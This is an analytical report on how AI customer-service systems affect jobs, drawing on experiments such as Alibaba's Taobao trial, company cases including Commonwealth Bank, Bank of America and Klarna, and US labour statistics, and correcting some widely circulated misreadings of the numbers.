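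That offset may not extend to customers a bot has already failed to help. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long randomised experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. AI assistance sped up service but sometimes backfired, and did badly when agents had to recover from an earlier service failure. Such conversations could become a larger part of the job as bots handle more simple contacts.

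A telemarketing experiment that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review gives more direct evidence on how harder remaining work affects staff. The company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, some of whom had a chatbot that first screened out uninterested customers. Those agents had harder conversations, which the less skilled completed more slowly and reported finding stressful, while the more skilled reported greater motivation and satisfaction. The sample of agents was small, but the result suggests that the employees who gain most from AI advice may lose most when AI takes their easy cases.

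### AI systems that answer customers themselves

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) compares chatbots to gatekeepers, which handle some requests and send the rest to an agent. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested such a chatbot on its shopping platform, Taobao, in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the experiment, which covered 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 of the 647 agents, chosen at random, supervised an AI system that answered some of their customers, while the rest answered every chat themselves.

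An older chatbot tried to solve customers' problems first, so agents received only the chats it had not resolved. Taobao's software classified 5.8% of these as standard enough for the new system, which handled 11,069 of them and finished 35% without an agent taking over. The new system therefore completed about two of every hundred chats the old chatbot had not resolved.

Wang and colleagues matched each of the 11,069 chats with a similar one that an agent in the other group had handled alone. The table gives their logarithmic estimates of duration as percentages.

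| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customer rating (out of 5) | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system finished it alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software called in an agent because the request was too hard for the AI system | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| An agent stepped in without waiting for the software | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) |
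| Software called in an agent because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |

Chats that agents took over ran longer than chats that agents had handled from the start, but the duration includes the time customers first spent with the AI system, so it does not show that agents spent more time on them. After taking over, agents sent between 9 and 10 messages on average, compared with about 14 in an average Taobao chat. Across all the chats that the AI system handled, including those it finished alone, agents sent about 6.4 messages per chat, less than half the usual number. The actual reduction in agents' work was probably smaller, because requests simple enough for the AI system may have needed fewer messages anyway and because agents also spent time watching it.

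Frustrated customers were the hardest to help. Agents who took over their chats replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. Agents who stepped in before the software called them did better, so late handover may have been part of the problem. But agents chose which chats to enter early and may have picked those that were easier to save.

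Overall, chats became about 3% shorter, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. About two-thirds of the time saved came from chats that the AI system took no part in. Agents usually had about three chats open at once, and when the AI system handled some of them, agents switched away from the others less often. Those other chats became 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points.

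Agents with the AI system had about as many chats open at once as agents without it, so shorter chats should have let each agent complete about 3% more per hour. At a fixed volume of chats, that would equal the work of about 1,200 of Taobao's roughly 38,000 agents. The company did not save these agents' pay during the experiment, because it paid agents for each chat, including those that the AI system finished.

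The results on repeat contacts are more encouraging than the health insurer's. Customers whose chats the AI system finished alone were no more likely to contact Taobao about the same issue within a week than those who had dealt with an agent. However, matching agents is a demanding test only if agents usually solve the problem, and 43% of all the chats led to a repeat contact. When Wang and colleagues analysed their data by the hour instead of by the day, repeat contacts rose significantly for the kinds of chat that the AI system could handle. The experiment also did not count new questions that the AI system's answers might have prompted.

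The low share of automated chats reflects a system from 2024. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a co-author of the Alibaba study, said in the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that complete automation of customer service is still far away. But by 2026 at least one other company's support system was automating most of its work. The most common reason for handovers at Taobao was that the chat was too hard for the system, and a more capable system would hand over fewer chats for that reason. It might not reduce handovers from customers who simply want a person.

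Employers may also accept somewhat worse results from AI systems because they cost less. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compared an AI sales system, which told visitors it was an AI, with 59 human chat staff in the field at 20 websites, mostly for furniture shops, hotels and holiday rentals. The researchers set the standard that the system should make no more than 10% fewer sales among visitors who engaged with it, reasoning that a site would accept a modest shortfall if each conversation cost much less. If employers reason the same way, lower customer ratings alone won't protect human agents' jobs.

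### From one firm to an industry

These studies measure well how a tool affects one customer's calls or one agent's output, but they can't show how it affects employment across an industry, partly because of their design. Alibaba's chat routing stayed the same throughout its experiment, which made the two groups of agents easy to compare. But this also meant the experiment could not show whether faster service would eventually bring in more chats and offset some of the labour saved.

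A study of one firm can also miss changes in staffing at its competitors. Campbell and Frei found that online banking customers were more likely to stay with the bank, and that the bank later gained market share in areas where more of its customers banked online. Its branches may have needed more staff as a result, while rival banks that lost customers to it may have needed fewer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study does not show what happens to total employment or wages. They could not observe how many people the software company hired or what skills it looked for. They add that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by developing AI systems that replace agents altogether.

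To estimate effects on jobs, researchers would need to compare whole labour markets that adopted the tools at different times, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with cities that switched to dial telephones. That is much harder with software that a company can introduce everywhere in one day. Alibaba gave its AI system to all the agents the day after the experiment ended, so Taobao no longer had a group without it. Even a full count of jobs could miss the effect there, because Taobao's agents are gig workers paid per chat. If the AI system takes over more of their work, their earnings could fall while all 38,000 remain on the platform.

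## What companies report about automated customer service

Companies that use AI systems to serve all their customers know more about the effect on staffing than any outside researcher, but they publish only some of what they know. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, is an unusually well-documented case because a union, journalists and the bank's software supplier have each published some of the details. In 2025 the bank tried to cut phone staff in Australia and had to reverse the decision. By July 2026 it was adding Australian staff, while hundreds of contractors in South Africa who had answered its customers' chats had reportedly lost their jobs.

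### Forty-five jobs cut and restored

In June 2025 the bank put a voice bot on its enquiry line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist if necessary. In July the bank said it would cut 45 phone jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that the bank would also cut the jobs of another 45 employees, who answered customers' written messages.

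A reduction of 2,000 calls a week was too small to justify 45 job cuts. Microsoft, which built a contact platform with the bank, says the bank handles 50,000 calls a day. If every day is equally busy, the bot removed about 0.6% of calls. The 45 jobs were 1.9% of the 2,400 contact centre staff that the Australian Financial Review reported in 2024. If calls averaged six minutes and each agent worked 120 productive hours a month, the bot saved the work of about seven agents. It may also have shortened other calls by sending people straight to the right specialist, but the bank gave the number of calls as its reason for the cuts.

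A 0.6% change is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in call volume. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were in fact rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the 45 phone job cuts and apologised. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. A spokesperson quoted by The Market Online said the roles "were not redundant".

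Calls rose after the bot was introduced, but they might have risen by more without it. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the claim in some press reports that the bot increased calls.

The reversal did not save every job. The bank let the affected staff choose between staying and a payout, The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports. One of them, Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test the chatbot's answers, chose to leave, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The bank had about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail division when it announced the cuts, so it could in principle have moved all 45 people into them without reducing its total staff.

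### The contractors in Johannesburg

By mid-2026 the bank's messaging service seemed to be far more automated than its phone line. *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (UC Today, 2026) and reports in other outlets said the service resolved almost nine in ten conversations without an agent. Microsoft made a narrower claim, that about 84.6% of "self-service messaging interactions" in May 2026 ended with a resolution inside the messaging channel. This figure excludes phone calls and, like any resolution rate, depends on what the company counts as resolved.

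The high rate was not new. In November 2024, Commonwealth Bank (2024) said that its messaging platform received more than 50,000 enquiries a day and could not answer 10% of them. The 2024 and 2026 percentages may measure different things, so they don't show whether the service improved or got worse. Volume had grown to five times its level of five years earlier, so the unanswered 10%, about 5,000 enquiries a day, equalled half of all the messages the bank had received daily five years before. People still had plenty to do, and many of them worked for Nutun, an outsourcer with a call centre near Johannesburg.

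Brunskill's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI* summarises a July 2026 Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the operation said hundreds of overseas staff on the bank's chat service had lost their jobs. Current and former Nutun employees said AI was taking a growing share of their work as the bank scaled back its contract with the company. One person estimated that the bank would save tens of millions of dollars a year. Nutun did not comment, and the bank said it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in six months.

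Nobody has published the exact number of contractors, and the sources are anonymous. But if the report is right, the same change looks different depending on which headcount is used.

| What an observer counts | What the count shows for the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The bank's Australian contact centre staff | A rise of more than 140, or about 6% of the 2,400 reported in 2024 |
| The bank's whole workforce, about 49,000 people | Almost nothing, since 140 is 0.3% of the total and cuts elsewhere outweigh it |
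| Customer service workers in Australia | A rise of up to 140 |
| Nutun's employees | A fall of hundreds, unless Nutun moved them to other clients |
| Customer service workers in South Africa | The same fall, unless they found similar work |
| Everyone who answers the bank's customers | A fall, if Nutun removed more than 140 people |

Even the rise in Australia is uncertain. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* describes the 140 as people the bank had hired since the start of the year, and some new hires replace people who leave. If only 12% of 2,400 staff left each year, the bank would need to hire 144 people every six months to stay the same size. Contact centres commonly lose agents several times faster.

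People Matters also points out that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy duties in Australian law. In 2025 a union took the bank to a tribunal over 45 employees and won. The Nutun workers had no comparable protection from the bank. An employer that expects a dispute over every domestic job has a reason to cut offshore jobs first, and outsourced work is often the easiest to automate. Employment in the company's home country would then be among the last figures to fall.

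Nutun has built its own AI debt collector, called Zoey. The company tested it in South Africa and planned to offer it worldwide from November 2026, according to *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Nutun says Zoey will augment its workforce, not replace it.

### What Bank of America's 11,000 equivalents mean

Bank of America says little about people who lost work to its chatbot, Erica, but it has estimated how much work the chatbot does. In the February transcript of its *BofA Securities Financial Services Conference* (2026), chief executive Brian Moynihan said that "11,000 FTE equivalents" go through Erica each day. FTE means full-time equivalent, so the figure is the number of full-time employees who would have done the same work. This is the company's own estimate, and Moynihan did not explain how it was calculated.

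Other figures from the bank can be used to test the estimate. EMARKETER's *Bank of America's digital prowess keeps growing* reports that 20.6 million customers used Erica nearly 700 million times in 2025. Fox Business' *Bank of America CEO* quotes Moynihan as saying in an interview that each interaction "would've been a phone call or a visit to a branch or something else". If all 700 million had been six-minute phone calls, the bank would have needed about 48,600 more agents, assuming the usual 120 productive hours per agent each month. That is 2.7 times the 18,000 customer service representatives it employs.

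The estimate of 11,000 is much more cautious. It assumes that each interaction replaces 81 seconds of an employee's time, which is equivalent to 23% of interactions replacing a six-minute call. Even 11,000 may be too high. Bank of America (2023) said that personalised and proactive insights made up more than 60% of engagement with Erica. For example, customers used it to keep track of subscriptions 3.6 million times a month and to hear about refunds from shops 863,000 times. Few of them would have phoned the bank about either. If the share was still 60% in 2025, about 57% of the remaining interactions would have to replace six-minute calls for the estimate to hold.

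Bank of America (2025) gives another reason to doubt the figure of 11,000 agents. It reports that customers spent 18.7 million hours conversing with Erica between its launch in 2018 and August 2025. In a single year, 11,000 agents would spend almost as long on contacts, 15.8 million hours. Phone calls take longer because an agent has to identify the caller and write notes, but the figure still looks more like an upper estimate than a count of jobs the bank would otherwise have had to fill.

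Even 11,000 automated jobs would not show up in the bank's total headcount. The bank employed 213,000 people in January 2026, about the same as in 2015, although Moynihan says the company has grown by 30% to 50% in some areas. Over a longer period, its consumer business shrank from 100,000 people to 50,000 and from 6,000 branches to 3,700. Its risk department grew from no more than 3,000 people to at least 7,000. Erica can't explain most of the decline in consumer banking, because the whole company had already shrunk from a peak of 305,000 to about 213,000 by 2015, three years before the chatbot launched.

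Much of the recent change came through hiring. In Bank of America's *BAC Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, finance chief Alastair Borthwick said that the bank had hired about 17,000 people in 2025 just to replace those who left, and that it considers whether to refill each job. Those hires equal 8% of the workforce. Moynihan told investors that the bank could cut its headcount by not hiring the 1,000 or more people it would otherwise take on each month. It has also moved staff, including about 1,000 from branches to business banking. When a customer service job disappears through unfilled vacancies or transfers, no one is laid off, so no employee can report losing the job to Erica.

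AI that advises customer service agents can also save labour without visible job cuts. Bank of America (2026) says that more than 18,000 employees use EricaAssist, which suggests answers during calls and shortens the average call by nearly a minute. If calls used to last six minutes, that would save nearly a sixth of the time, or the work of almost 3,000 representatives. The bank has not announced job cuts on that scale.

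### Layoffs, unfilled jobs and cancelled contracts

Other companies' figures often combine several ways of shrinking a service team, such as dismissing agents, leaving jobs empty when people quit, moving staff to other work or reducing a contract with an outsourcer. The table shows what each company has disclosed or journalists have reported.

| Company | Latest figure | Whom or what it counts | How the jobs went |
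|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 phone jobs, 2025; hundreds of chat jobs, reported July 2026 | Employees; an outsourcer's staff | Layoffs, later withdrawn; a smaller contract |
| Bank of America | 11,000 staff-equivalents, February 2026 | Work done by Erica | Unfilled vacancies and redeployment |
| Klarna | About 700 staff-equivalents; plans to hire again, 2025 | Work done by an AI system | The 700 figure doesn't show this |
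| Salesforce | About 9,000 to 5,000, 2025 | Support staff | The total doesn't separate layoffs from other reductions |
| Microsoft | About 50,000 to 40,000 "in recent years", reported 2026 | Employees and contractors | A mix that the figure doesn't separate |
| Uber | 10% of its community operations team, July 2026 | The company's customer support operation | Job cuts |
| Hyatt | 30% of support staff for the Americas, 2025 | In-house staff only | Layoffs |

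Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known example of a company reversing course on automated customer service, though only partly. According to ITPro, Klarna boasted that AI could do the work of around 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it would bring on more human agents, while customers who wanted only basic help could still use AI. So the bot may have kept doing the work of around 700 people while Klarna recruited for a premium service. Klarna didn't give the net change in the number of people answering its customers in either announcement.

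Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company's support staff fell from about 9,000 to 5,000, which matches the 4,000 roles in Rogelberg's article. His explanation, that he needed fewer people, is unusually direct, though Salesforce sells AI systems for customer service.

Microsoft's figure is less certain because it comes from one unnamed person. Judson Althoff, the company's sales chief, also said that AI saves it about $750 million a year in customer service costs, according to the Bloomberg article quoted at length in Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*. If all of that came from having 10,000 fewer workers, each had cost about $75,000 a year. That is plausible for an American employee but high for a contractor in the Philippines or India, so either the company cut mainly expensive jobs or the saving includes other things, such as shorter calls.

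Uber linked its cuts to AI but did not say AI had replaced the people who left. A spokesperson told reporters that the company wanted to simplify operations, have staff work together in person and "continue to embrace AI". According to an internal memo quoted by UC Today, Uber could not expand the technology "on top of fragmented processes". The cuts seem more like a reorganisation to prepare for automation than a sign that automation had already made a tenth of the team unnecessary.

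Hyatt automates booking changes and requests for receipts, and the head of its AI team told Bloomberg that lower support costs were "clearly a driver". But a spokesperson said that the 2025 layoffs had nothing to do with AI. The layoff figure covers only in-house staff, so it can't show whether the work went to bots, went to outside contractors or was no longer done.

### What surveys of managers add

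A survey could correct for the attention that a few large companies receive, but the ones that ITPro summarises do not, partly because the article gives no sample sizes or survey questions. It cites research from May 2025 in which half of companies expected that by 2027 they would drop their plans for AI to take over support jobs. That could mean half of all companies, or half of those that had such plans. Either way, the figure does not show how many agents companies have already let go.

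ITPro also reports that a third of technology leaders in the UK had cut staff in favour of AI, and that 55% of those who did so admitted acting too hastily. This implies that about 18% of all the leaders surveyed had cut staff and thought they had moved too fast. But technology leaders' answers cover programmers and office staff as well as agents. To measure how many service managers have cut agents because of AI, a survey would have to ask them directly. It would need separate questions about layoffs, unfilled vacancies and outsourcing contracts, because a manager at Bank of America, for example, could truthfully answer "no" to a question about layoffs.

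Forecasts are even easier to misread. The research firm Forrester estimated that AI would affect almost half of customer service roles by 2030. A role is affected if software takes over part of it. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett said the number of future job losses was impossible to determine. A later article in Information Age reported this as a forecast that up to half of US customer service roles could be "affected by job losses".

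### Who benefits from crediting AI

Executives who want to cut costs have a reason to mention AI, because investors may take a layoff as a sign of weak sales but reward one that looks like innovation. Bloomberg also describes pressure on executives to show that they are adopting AI. When Commonwealth Bank restored the 45 jobs, the Finance Sector Union warned that banks were using AI to disguise cost-cutting. A later round of cuts at the bank's subsidiary Bankwest gives the warning some support, since automation directly affected six of the 43 roles being eliminated (Bloomberg, 2026).

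The union has an interest too, since a larger count of job losses strengthens its case. It says the bank has cut nearly 800 roles, in 2026 according to People Matters and over the past year according to Information Age. Many of these were technology, operations and human resources jobs, and the union alleges that the bank then advertised some of the technology roles through its Indian subsidiary. If so, the bank moved those jobs abroad, and their loss is not evidence of automation.

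Employers can also have reasons to play down AI. Customers may dislike bots, and remaining staff may fear losing their jobs too. In July 2026 Microsoft announced 4,800 job cuts and said that AI was not replacing the people affected (Betz, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*). This does not contradict Althoff's savings, which concern customer service, because the cuts may have fallen elsewhere. But Althoff has good reason to emphasize the savings, because he runs a sales operation whose customers are deciding whether to buy the same software.

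Companies that sell automation software have the most obvious reason to exaggerate its effects. In *Automating Call Centers with AI*, a 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, Matthias Goehler of the support software company Zendesk predicted that AI would replace about 80% of people in chat, email and other digital channels within a year or two. He expected phone work to take three to five years. In the same article, Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, which advises buyers of such software, said, "We're not seeing headcount dropping". Ashish Nagar, who runs the AI company Level AI, told UC Today that customer service jobs would fall by 10% to 30% over five to ten years. He argued that the older systems a bot must connect to would slow the change more than the AI itself would.

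Statements about automation are most credible when they go against the speaker's interests. Josh Streets of ICMI, which exists to promote contact centres, told Communications of the ACM that he would be lying if he said AI wasn't replacing people. Several outsourcing companies have warned their investors that clients' use of AI could reduce revenue and margins, according to Outlook Business.

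## Customer service jobs in national statistics and payroll records

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts customer service representatives at every kind of employer, including companies that never announce automation. Its yearly survey shows that the number of representatives has begun to fall quickly. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 2,595,750 in May 2025. That was 130,180 fewer than a year earlier, a drop of 4.8%, while total US employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*.

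### The rise and fall of the US count

| May of | Customer service representatives | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2.07 million | |
| 2016 | 2.71 million | +2.5% |
| 2019 | 2.92 million | +2.5% |
| 2023 | 2.86 million | −0.5% |
| 2024 | 2.73 million | −4.6% |
| 2025 | 2.60 million | −4.8% |

Customer service employment grew by 41% from 2005 to 2019, although customers were moving many simple requests to websites and apps. By 2025 it was lower than in 2016. The survey doesn't count customer contacts, so it can't show how much work machines took over in either period.

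Comparing distant years is risky because the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its occupational codes after 2018 and its definition of a representative has narrowed. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* describes people who answer customers' enquiries and "handle and resolve complaints", whereas the current definition centres on basic or scripted answers. Some workers may therefore have left the count without changing jobs. But this can't explain the recent fall, because every estimate since 2021 uses the same codes. Sampling error, which the bureau put at about 0.5% of the 2023 figure, can't explain it either.

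It is harder to tell how quickly the jobs disappeared, because each estimate pools three years of data. The May 2024 and May 2025 estimates share four of their six survey rounds. For the newer estimate, the bureau replaced the rounds from November 2021 and May 2022 with those from November 2024 and May 2025. If every round counted equally, the published change would be a third of the change between the dropped rounds and the added ones, which are three years apart. The published loss of 130,180 jobs would then reflect a loss of about 390,000 over three years, or an average of about 130,000 a year.

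In the real calculation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates each workplace's total employment to the latest records, so only the mix of occupations lags. Still, the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that pooling limits the survey's usefulness for comparing years, and *OEWS Wages*, from California's labour agency, the EDD, discourages such comparisons.

A survey of households places almost all of the loss in 2024. It counted 2,157,000 full-time representatives in 2023, 1,936,000 in 2024 and 1,928,000 in 2025, according to *Employed full time* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The household and employer surveys largely agree on the size of the fall over the two years, at 11% and 9% respectively. Pooling could explain why the employer survey spreads the loss more evenly. The household figures are noisier, though, and leave out part-time workers.

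The Daily Herald also gives figures for 18 occupations, with about 10 million workers, that the bureau considers exposed to AI. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers grew quickly, employment in these occupations fell by 1.6%, or roughly 145,000 jobs, in the year to May 2025. Customer service representatives accounted for most of that net decline, losing 130,180 jobs.

### A loss of 218,000 that mixes two series

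A more dramatic version of these numbers has circulated in the contact centre industry. Lewis writes in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* that more than 218,000 frontline roles disappeared between 2024 and 2025, leaving a workforce of 2,595,750, below the 2,673,300 that the government had expected for 2034. Lewis, who writes for a voice AI company, credits the figures to CMP Research, a firm that serves the industry.

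The 2025 figure comes from the employer survey, which leaves out self-employed people. The 2034 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate projections series, which includes them and put the number of representatives in 2024 at 2,814,000. Subtracting the survey's 2025 figure of 2,595,750 from that gives 218,250, so the claim appears to come from comparing a 2024 figure from the larger series with a 2025 figure from the smaller one. Only 130,180 of the 218,250 is a fall in employment. The other 88,070 is the difference between the two series in 2024.

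The 2034 figure also looks slightly wrong. It is exactly 95% of 2,814,000, as if someone had applied the rounded decline of 5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) gives a projected decline of 153,700 jobs, or 5.5%, which implies about 2,660,300 representatives in 2034.

The next table compares figures within each series. The figures for 2025 and 2035 in the right-hand column come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

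| | Employer survey | Projections series |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 2,814,000 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 2,666,000 |
| Change in one year | −130,180 (−4.8%) | −148,000 (−5.3%) |
| Projected for 2034, earlier edition | | 2,660,300 |
| Projected for 2035, new edition | | 2,524,100 |

The 218,000 figure is therefore exaggerated, but "nine years early" is nearly right. In the projections series, the 2025 figure was only 5,700 above the level the bureau had expected for 2034, so the series recorded 96% of the expected ten-year decline in one year. However, the 2024 and 2025 figures come from different editions of the projections, so revisions may account for part of the change. The bureau also builds the series partly from the employer survey, and some of the jobs missing from the 2025 figure may have gone in 2023 or 2024.

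Lewis also calls these people the contact centre workforce, though most of them work outside contact centres. In 2023 general merchandise retailers employed 188,580 representatives, more than the 134,890 at banks and other lenders, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of those counted probably work at returns desks and never answer a phone.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' new projection for customer service jobs starts from the lower 2025 figure and applies almost the same percentage decline as before, 5.3% over ten years. That is an average loss of about 14,000 jobs a year, a tenth of the loss in the latest year. Another loss that large would take the occupation below the level projected for 2035. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows employment falling by 4.0% across office and administrative work and growing by 3.5% in the economy as a whole. The bureau hasn't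 treated the recent fall in customer service jobs as the start of a new trend.

The bureau still expects 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, down from 341,700 in the earlier edition. All of these openings would be to replace people who leave the occupation or stop working. If about 290,000 representatives leave each year, employers could cut 148,000 jobs without layoffs by leaving about half of one year's vacancies unfilled.

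### How Goldman Sachs measured the gap in call centres

Economists at Goldman Sachs reported much larger numbers in August 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*, they found that call centre employment was 39% below trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. These gaps compare actual employment with an extrapolation of its earlier trend. They include both jobs that disappeared and jobs that would have existed had the earlier growth continued, so a 39% gap doesn't mean that 39% of call centre workers lost their jobs.

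To build one, an economist chooses a base period, measures its average growth rate and projects that rate forward:

expected employment = employment at the end of the base period × (1 + growth rate)^years since

trend gap = (actual employment − expected employment) ÷ expected employment

The choice of base period can greatly change the answer. The table applies the formula to the US count of customer service representatives, a different and much larger group than the workers in Goldman's call centre industry. Actual employment is 2.60 million in every row.

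| Base period | Growth per year | Expected in 2025 | Trend gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | +2.5% | 3.39 million | −23% |
| 2016–2019 | +2.5% | 3.39 million | −23% |
| 2005–2023 | +1.8% | 2.96 million | −12% |
| 2016–2023 | +0.8% | 2.90 million | −11% |
| 2019–2023 | −0.5% | 2.83 million | −8% |

The size of the gap depends much more on the base period's final year than on its starting year. If the period ends in 2019, growth before the pandemic counts as normal and any slower growth since then counts as a shortfall. If it ends in 2023, the stagnation after 2019 becomes part of the trend, so less is attributed to later events. Economists also have to choose between constant percentage growth and a straight line. For a base period of 2005 to 2019, the gap is 23% with constant percentage growth and 21% with a straight line.

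The 2005–2019 row shows a shortfall of about 790,000 representatives. About 324,000 of those jobs existed in 2019 and were gone by 2025. The other 466,000 never existed, and whether they count as lost depends on whether demand would have kept growing at the old rate.

Goldman's 39% US gap is too wide for the choice of trend alone to explain. The industry must have shrunk considerably unless it had been growing extremely fast. If it had grown by 3% a year until the end of 2022 and the economists extrapolated that growth to the middle of 2026, the gap would mean that employment had fallen by about 32% since the end of 2022. If they extrapolated the same growth from the end of 2019, employment would have fallen by about 26% since then.

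The industry count can fall without automation, because companies also move calls overseas or to their own offices. Rogelberg reported in August that American companies are still hiring call centre workers abroad. Worldwide, call centre employment is only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. This smaller decline suggests that some of the lost American jobs moved abroad.

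The German gap may be better evidence of automation, because far fewer people in low-wage countries can settle a billing dispute in German than in English. German companies do use call centres abroad, so offshoring could still explain part of the 27%. The Canadian figure is harder to interpret, because Canadian call centres can serve American companies and lose that work to cheaper countries.

Goldman concluded that AI's effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". City AM's *Goldman* reports that, across the whole workforce in the United States, France and Canada, an occupation with 10% more of its work exposed to AI had annual headcount growth only 0.1 percentage points lower. The effect on American entry-level workers was more than twice as large. If the relationship were linear, even a fully exposed occupation would lose only about one percentage point of growth a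 year. But the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% while total employment grew by 0.8%, a difference of more than five points. Either AI has affected customer service far more than other exposed work, or something else was also reducing the number of jobs.

### Young workers in American payroll records

Payroll records can show which workers the decline affected, and they are available sooner than national surveys. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then tracked employment in each occupation by age group.

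From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. Customer service and software development were the two leading examples. The number of young customer service representatives fell after 2022, while the number of older ones held up.

Some employers were having a bad year, so the researchers also compared exposed and unexposed occupations within the same firm in the same month. In that comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to that of young workers in the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and young workers did not fall behind in the same way where people mainly used it for help with their own work. Pay changed much less than employment.

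In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same researchers put the employment gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs at 19%, but they did not find a general loss of jobs.

This pattern is surprising because AI advice helped novices most in the earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, and that help should have made them more attractive to hire. One explanation is that bots took over the simple contacts that employers used to give beginners, leaving fewer entry-level jobs. Another is that better tools let existing staff absorb the work of people who left. The payroll records don't show which contacts workers answer, so they can't separate the two explanations.

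The young workers' losses are too small to account for the fall in the national count. Even if a fifth of all representatives were aged 22 to 25, a 19% loss in that group would reduce the total by less than 4%, compared with the 9% fall in the employer survey between 2023 and 2025. Older representatives, or those under 22, must have lost jobs as well. This conflicts with the payroll evidence that older workers' employment held up.

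The difference may come from which employers the records cover. The Stanford researchers followed only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, so that changes in its customer list wouldn't be mistaken for changes in employment. Their sample would miss outsourcers that closed, as well as jobs at companies that began buying customer service abroad and dropped out of the sample. The official survey also moves agents who take on more skilled duties into other occupations, though their employers may keep the old job titles.

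A measure of exposure to AI also partly measures exposure to offshoring, because work that a language model can do from a script is often work that a person in another country can do from the same script. The researchers found the same pattern when they excluded jobs that people can do remotely. This is reassuring about the general result but less so about customer service, because much of its work can be done remotely.

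### Danish workers who used chatbots

The best-known evidence against an early effect is a study of Danish workers, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including customer support. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Because workers who choose to use chatbots may differ in other ways from those who don't, they also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not.

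"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations studied, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, so a lack of adoption does not explain the result. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but little of that saving led to higher pay.

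This result is less reassuring for customer service than it looks, because the Danish study measures what happens when employees use chatbots themselves. A bank that puts a bot in front of its phone line can remove half the calls without any agent opening ChatGPT. Agents at that bank would count as non-adopters, and any hours they lost would make adopters look better by comparison. The design is therefore poorly suited to measuring the effects of deflection, though it works well for AI assistance.

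Tracking individual workers also misses people employers never hired. A customer support agent who kept her job in 2024 would appear in the records with normal hours and pay, even if her employer had stopped recruiting.

### Missing hires and missing jobs

In a November 2026 report with RAISE US, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

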